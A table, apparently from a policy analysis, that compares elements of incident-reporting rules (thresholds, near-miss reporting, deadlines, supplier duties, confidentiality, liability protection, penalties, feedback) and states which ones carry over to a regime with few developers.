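| Threshold | Combine numbers with judgment | Damage is countable and shows what matters | Change: use boundaries crossed instead of losses |
| Near misses | Require reports of harmless intrusions, not blocked attempts | Companies keep logs and can tell the two apart | Carries over, with minimum monitoring rules |
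| Deadline | Short notice first, details later | Early facts are useful but incomplete | Carries over strongly |
| Content | Ask a few questions in standard terms | A shared vocabulary exists | Carries over in part: the vocabulary is missing, but better records are possible |
| Supplier duties | Both sides report | Each side holds different evidence | Carries over, with lighter duties for smaller companies |
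| Confidentiality | Keep reports secret and publish totals | Many companies report | Change: publish short notices that name the developer |
| Liability protection | Protect the report, not the conduct | The reporter is mainly a victim | Carries over only where no outsider suffers |
| Penalties | Raise the chance of detection as well as the fine | Outsiders can discover the event | Change: add inspections, which are practical with few developers |
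| Feedback | Send specific warnings quickly | The agency knows what recipients don't | Carries over for warnings; replace statistics with investigations |
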